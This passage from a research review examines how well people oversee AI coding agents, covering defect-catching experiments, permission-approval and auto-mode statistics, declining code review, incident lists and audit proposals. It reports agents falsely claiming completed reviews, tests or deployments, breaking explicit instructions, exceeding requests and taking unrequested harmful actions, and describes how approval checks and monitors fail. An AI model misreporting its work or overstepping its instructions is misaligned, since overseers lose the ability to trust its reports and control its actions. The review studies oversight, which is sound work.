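Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The biggest loss came from general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this error, because the total should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not.

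People catch a much larger share of errors when they know what to test. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Feedback seems to have helped, as it did in the experiments with advice. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. They chose better what to check and understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and participants also learned from the feedback that the tasks contained traps.

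A visible failure may make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

These participants could read the code, but many people now build programs with AI and judge them only by running them. In a survey, *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), the only respondents who reported never checking the code before using it were non-developers. In *FlowCheck* (2026), researchers had three AI systems build four small web applications and then change them in stages. They compared each version with a list of expectations written beforehand and found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and from every system. An ordinary user has no such list and may never try the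 broken feature.

Approval alone does not show how carefully a reviewer checked the work, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents*, about agents that do scientific research. If the record holds only decisions to accept or reject, nobody can later tell a careful approval from a careless one.

Nobody yet knows whether showing code reviewers the agent's record would stop them from approving bad changes. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes an experiment in which some reviewers would see only the changed code, some would also see the raw record, and others would see selected evidence from it. The main measure would be how often they approve incorrect changes. Given the Microsoft results, this is a better measure than speed or confidence, which can both improve without people catching more errors.

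### The missing crossover experiment

None of these experiments can show how reliable an agent must be before it helps. That would require varying how often the agent is right and also having people do the same tasks without it. No published experiment with language-model agents seems to do both.

When the agent worked alone, its reliability on He and colleagues' tasks ranged from 0 to 98 percent, though the tasks also differed in many other ways. Somewhere between 44 and 78 percent, people's involvement stopped improving on the agent's work. This doesn't locate the crossover, the reliability at which an agent starts to improve on a person's work, because nobody did the tasks without the agent.

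Other experiments have an unaided baseline but only one level of reliability, and they test advice or assistance rather than an agent that does the work. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered 55 percent of questions correctly alone and 71 percent after consulting a language model that was right 75 percent of the time. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased the workload of people reading code, whatever their level of experience. Jones and colleagues varied reliability, but their advisers only argued for answers.

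The missing experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could record an agent's successes and failures on a set of tasks, then replay them so that one group saw an agent that succeeded on half the tasks, another saw one that succeeded on 70 percent, and a third saw one that succeeded on 90 percent. A fourth group would do the tasks by hand. The researchers would compare how much of each group's finished work was correct and how long it took. Another group could get the same work from the agent without its reports, to show what the reports add.

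The main obstacle is sample size. An experiment would need about 250 finished tasks in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 75 and 85 percent correct, and more if each person did several tasks. Microsoft's comparison of displays had 48 judgements for each display.

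## Records from deployment: how much people check and what gets through

Most of the experiments with agents had only a few dozen participants, but the companies that sell agents have records of millions of sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from other businesses' software that runs on its models. The people in these logs were doing their own work, often with something to lose, but nobody independently checked whether the agent's work was right. The logs are therefore better evidence of what people do than of whether their choices are wise.

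### Permission requests as alerts

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Each request works as an alert because it prompts the user to check the action before it happens. A user who rejects the request complies with the alert, and one who approves it treats it as a false alarm. Unlike an ordinary alarm, the request depends on the kind of action, not on any sign of trouble. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is therefore the share of these actions that are harmful, which is probably very low.

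Users approve nearly all requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93 percent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97 percent. Neither figure shows how carefully people read the requests. If 3 percent of requests were harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve the other 97 percent, but a user who read nothing could have the same approval rate if they occasionally rejected a request because they had changed their mind about the task.

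Telling these users apart requires knowing how people respond to a dangerous command. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

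If people reject 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and about 3 percent of ordinary ones, their *d′* is about 0.8. They can distinguish the two somewhat, but their threshold for objecting is so high that most dangerous commands get through. This estimate is rough because it combines testers with ordinary users, who may reject a harmless command for many reasons.

The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. The fall from 17 to 5 percent fits the cry-wolf effect, but the testers who had answered 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through quickest. Anthropic published the result to promote auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most requests. The check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

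In Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant study, people who could check an alarm nearly always did so, even when only one alarm in ten was true. Claude Code users can also check commands by reading them, but dangerous commands are probably much rarer than one in ten. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading a command properly takes 10 seconds and catches half the dangerous ones. A user then spends about five and a half hours reading for every dangerous command they stop. That time is worthwhile if the command would delete a production database, but not if it would overwrite a scratch file. Approving commands without reading them can therefore be reasonable for a user whose mistakes are easy to undo.

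People do object to other kinds of request, rejecting 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and concern what the user wants, which the user knows best. People also reject plans because they have thought of something better, so a rejected plan isn't necessarily a bad one. Still, the figure contrasts with the experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute*, which used the researchers' tasks rather than the participants' own. People there who could not edit the plans trusted 87 percent of them, good or bad.

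Many users have turned off most approval prompts. By June 2026, about 48 percent of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so the approval figures describe a setup that is being replaced.

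Anthropic also looked at how often harmful actions got past its users. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions and would be far lower for sessions in general.

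### Complacency or a better way of watching

People hand over more control as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.)

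One reading is that users become complacent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that users who approve prompt after prompt stop paying attention, and that long use of automation also weakens the skills they need to notice errors. It cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is to step in when needed. She called this one of the "ironies of automation". On this view, an experienced user who lets the agent run may no longer know the code well enough to notice errors.

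Anthropic prefers a different interpretation, that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. This explains why approvals and interruptions change together. It is also a sensible strategy if most actions are easy to undo, and Anthropic's model classified only 0.8 percent of the actions taken through other businesses' software as irreversible.

The rise in interruptions may not mean that experienced users watch the agent more closely. Users who approve every step have less need to interrupt because they can stop the agent by rejecting a request. Suppose users interrupt 1 percent of turns when they approve each step and 21 percent when the agent runs freely. If the share of free-running turns doubles from 20 to 40 percent, the overall interruption rate rises from 5 to 9 percent, even if nobody watches more closely. Separate interruption rates for the two modes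 would show how much of the rise comes from users letting the agent run freely more often. Another limitation is that the experienced group excludes everyone who gave up on the agent early.

Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. According to a model's classification of 500,000 interruptions, users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent, and in 17 percent they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they step in with context or a correction in about 3 percent of turns. Whether that is enough depends on how many turns contain an error.

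Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent failed less, which would not be complacency. But Anthropic released better models in the same months, so the success rate might have risen even if staff had become careless. Usage logs don't record how much a person should have checked, so they can't show whether anyone was complacent in the strict sense.

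The logs also include the agent's own requests for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking more often on harder tasks makes sense, since they presumably go wrong more often. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary and that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments. If the requests are treated as alarms, the logs show how many there were but not how many were hits or false alarms.

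### False reports that developers noticed

Researchers can also find out what goes wrong by reading users' complaints. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The developers had made the logs public themselves. About 60 percent of the sessions took place in code editors and the rest mostly in command-line tools such as Claude Code.

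Tang and colleagues counted a "misalignment" only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected. They had GPT-5.4 list these episodes in each session, with quotations, and then check whether the quotations supported each claim. The check rejected almost half of the 29,896 candidates, often because the developer had never complained or because the log did not include everything the agent had done. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 percent genuine.

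This left 16,118 episodes, or 0.78 per session. They were unevenly spread. If a session contained an episode, the chance that the next session on the same project did too was 52 percent, compared with 34 percent otherwise. If that pattern was stable, about two sessions in five contained at least one episode. An episode could count under more than one heading:

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
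|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported the state of its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| Made an error in running a command or tool | 2.9% |

In one case, a developer asked an agent to check item by item whether a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent replied that it had done a full review and all ten parts were in place. When the developer tried the feature, it gave an error because the database lacked a column it needed. In other cases, agents reported that uploads, tests or deployments had succeeded, but the developer's next message contradicted the report. Smyth and colleagues, who measured false claims of complete file reviews in the laboratory, also cite documented incidents in which agents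 claimed actions they had never taken.

The 22.6 percent is a share of complaints, not of all agents' reports. It corresponds to about 3,640 inaccurate reports, or one for every five or six sessions. Calculating a predictive value would also require the number of true success reports, which Tang and colleagues did not count. The number of false reports is also a minimum, because it includes only those that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat. The developer in the example found the error immediately by using the feature, but a false report that a rarely used backup works might go unnoticed for months.

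The measured rate of complaints also depends heavily on what counts as a complaint. Tang and colleagues found 0.05 episodes per turn in command-line sessions. An earlier study of 6,000 such sessions, which they cite and whose data they partly reuse, found that users pushed back in 41 percent of turns, about eight times that rate. Most of that pushback evidently did not meet Tang and colleagues' stricter definition.

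Over time, episodes became less frequent per turn, while inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. That share could grow without false reports becoming more common, if agents wrote less faulty code but misreported their work as often as before. When editors and command-line tools were analyzed separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The overall trend may therefore partly reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, where misreporting was more common.

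Most of the damage was small. In 90.5 percent of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and damage to a system was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes. But agents rarely corrected their mistakes unprompted. Only 1,504 episodes had a visible resolution, and the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91 percent of these and corrected itself in 3 percent. The damage may have stayed small partly because developers were watching, which is a reason for caution about letting agents run longer without supervision.

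### Code review and reverted changes

Companies have another chance to catch an agent's errors when a colleague reviews the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within a year. Ten months later, output per developer had risen by a factor of 2.09, and the company labelled about 90 percent of its changes as written by AI.

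Human review did not keep up:

| Share of all changes | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed changes, because the total number of changes also rose, to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. For every 100 changes before, 11 of which had no human review, there were about 310 afterwards, of which about 99 had none, a roughly ninefold increase in unreviewed changes. People did not work less at reviewing. On the same scale, the number of changes that received a written comment rose from about 39 to 65. The typical reviewer commented on as many changes per month as before and approved about twice as many without comment. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, but a reviewer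 who approves twice as many changes this way probably has less time for each.

Despite this, there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but total changes per developer rose by a factor of 1.8 on the same estimate. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

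People revert a change when they notice a problem and think it serious enough to undo the whole change. The revert rate would therefore have risen if AI-written code had often brought the product down, but it is a poor measure of errors that are hard to see, and it depends on how much people check. Suppose 2 percent of changes are bad enough to revert and people notice half of them, so 1 percent are reverted. If the share of bad changes doubles to 4 percent and people notice only a quarter, the revert rate is still 1 percent, but the number of bad changes left in the product rises from 1 to 3 per hundred changes. At this company, the share of changes reviewed by a human fell just as AI took over the writing, so the revert rate could have stayed flat even if more bad changes were getting through.

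Counting reverts also leaves out errors that people repair with a new change, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues note the same limits and conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse. People also discard a lot of agents' code before it could count as a revert. In the study of 6,000 command-line sessions, only 44 percent of agent-written code survived into the developers' final commits (saved versions of the project).

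Human review has declined more in some places than in others. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. From late 2025 to mid-2026, people reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no detectable AI involvement, as in early 2024. The rate for changes with detectable AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally. The gap therefore seems to come from a few very productive contributors rather than a general tendency to accept AI's work without review.

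The big difference was for accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 changes in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30 percent by 2026. In a fixed set of active projects, the later figure was about 40 percent, so some of the fall came from a shift in which projects were active. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use in only 17 percent of changes by the end, which they regard as a minimum. Some of the changes counted as human must therefore have been partly AI's work, which would make any real difference in review between AI and human changes harder to see.

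In both datasets, the amount of code to review seems to matter more than whether an AI wrote it. At the company, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they received slightly more comments. Reviewers had too much to review, like the busy participants in the alarm experiments, and apparently did not trust AI-written code more than other code.

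### Incident lists and court cases

Some errors go uncaught and become public. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI of all kinds. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three language models the titles and descriptions of its 1,339 incidents and asked whether each involved overreliance, here meaning that people used an AI system without enough checking or supervision. All three models answered yes for 147 incidents, or 11 percent.

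That count could easily be wrong by a factor of two. One researcher labelled 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' answers and agreed with the models on 78. The published results imply that, by the researcher's judgement, about 30 percent of the incidents the models picked out did not involve overreliance, and about 17 percent of those they passed over did. Applied to the whole database, these rates would give roughly 310 incidents instead of 147. This estimate is also rough, because it rests on one person's judgement and because the sample was supposed to include 50 incidents that the models had picked out, but the results count only 37. The incidents go back to 2015, so many involve older systems rather than language models.

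Court records give a much narrower count, but the evidence is clearer. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, covers court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that do not exist. The best-known early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. The list had 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026, it had grown to 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill.

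The list tripled in just over nine months, gaining about five cases a day. Years of publicity and penalties have not stopped people from filing citations they haven't checked. But more people may be using AI to write filings, and judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases. Charlotin has also built an automated citation checker, and may have found older decisions missing from the list. The growth therefore doesn't show that users have become more careless or models less accurate.

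Courts are unusually good at exposing this kind of error. The opposing side has a reason to check every citation, anyone with access to a legal database can do so in minutes, and a judge may describe the mistake in a public decision. Few other uses of AI have all these safeguards. For example, nobody has a similar incentive to check the sources in an internal business report. A low number of reported incidents in a field may therefore mean only that nobody is checking for errors.

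Even in court, the list includes only errors that a judge wrote about. Charlotin notes, in a description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that it does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in filings. It leaves out invented cases that lawyers caught before filing, and filings in which AI helped and every citation was real. If people had used AI for 200,000 filings, the 2,184 cases would be about 1 percent of them, and for 20 million they would be about 0.01 percent. The count would be the same either way, so an incident count alone cannot be turned into a reliability figure.

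### Estimating what nobody noticed

An organisation can estimate both missing numbers if it collects records for that purpose. It can estimate how often an agent's work goes well by thoroughly checking a random sample of ordinary tasks, including those nobody complained about. It can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some and counting how many they catch. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted false success reports and, in the same period, 12 real ones. If the real reports are as hard to spot as the planted ones, reviewers caught about 40% of them, so there were about 30 in total and about 18 got through.

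Anthropic's test with dangerous commands used the same idea, but with paid testers instead of people doing their normal work. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal, "oversight red-teaming", in which an organisation directs an AI to sabotage the organisation's own research and checks whether its safeguards detect the sabotage. As proposed, this mainly tests automated safeguards.

They propose testing people's understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose a piece of AI-assisted work and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, any release that depended on the work would have to wait. Unlike a log of approvals, such an audit would show whether the people who approved a change had understood it. It would not show whether the change was correct, since people can understand a design well and still overlook a fault in it.
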